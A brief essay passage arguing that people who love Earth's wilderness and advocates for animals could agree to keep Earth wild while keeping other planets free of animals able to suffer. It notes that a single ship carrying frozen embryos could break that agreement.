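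Keeping Earth wild and spreading wildlife beyond it are separate decisions. Someone who loves the Amazon for its history has no reason to want a copy on another planet, since the copy would lack that history. Wilderness lovers and animal advocates could therefore agree to leave Earth wild and keep everywhere else free of animals that can suffer. They might still allow plants and microbes elsewhere, since animals took roughly three billion years to appear on Earth and a guardian would have plenty of time to notice them evolving.

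People who value life for its own sake would lose a great deal under this agreement. A single ship carrying frozen embryos could break it, and the result would be hard to reverse, because once another planet had its own forests and herds, some people would want to preserve those too.
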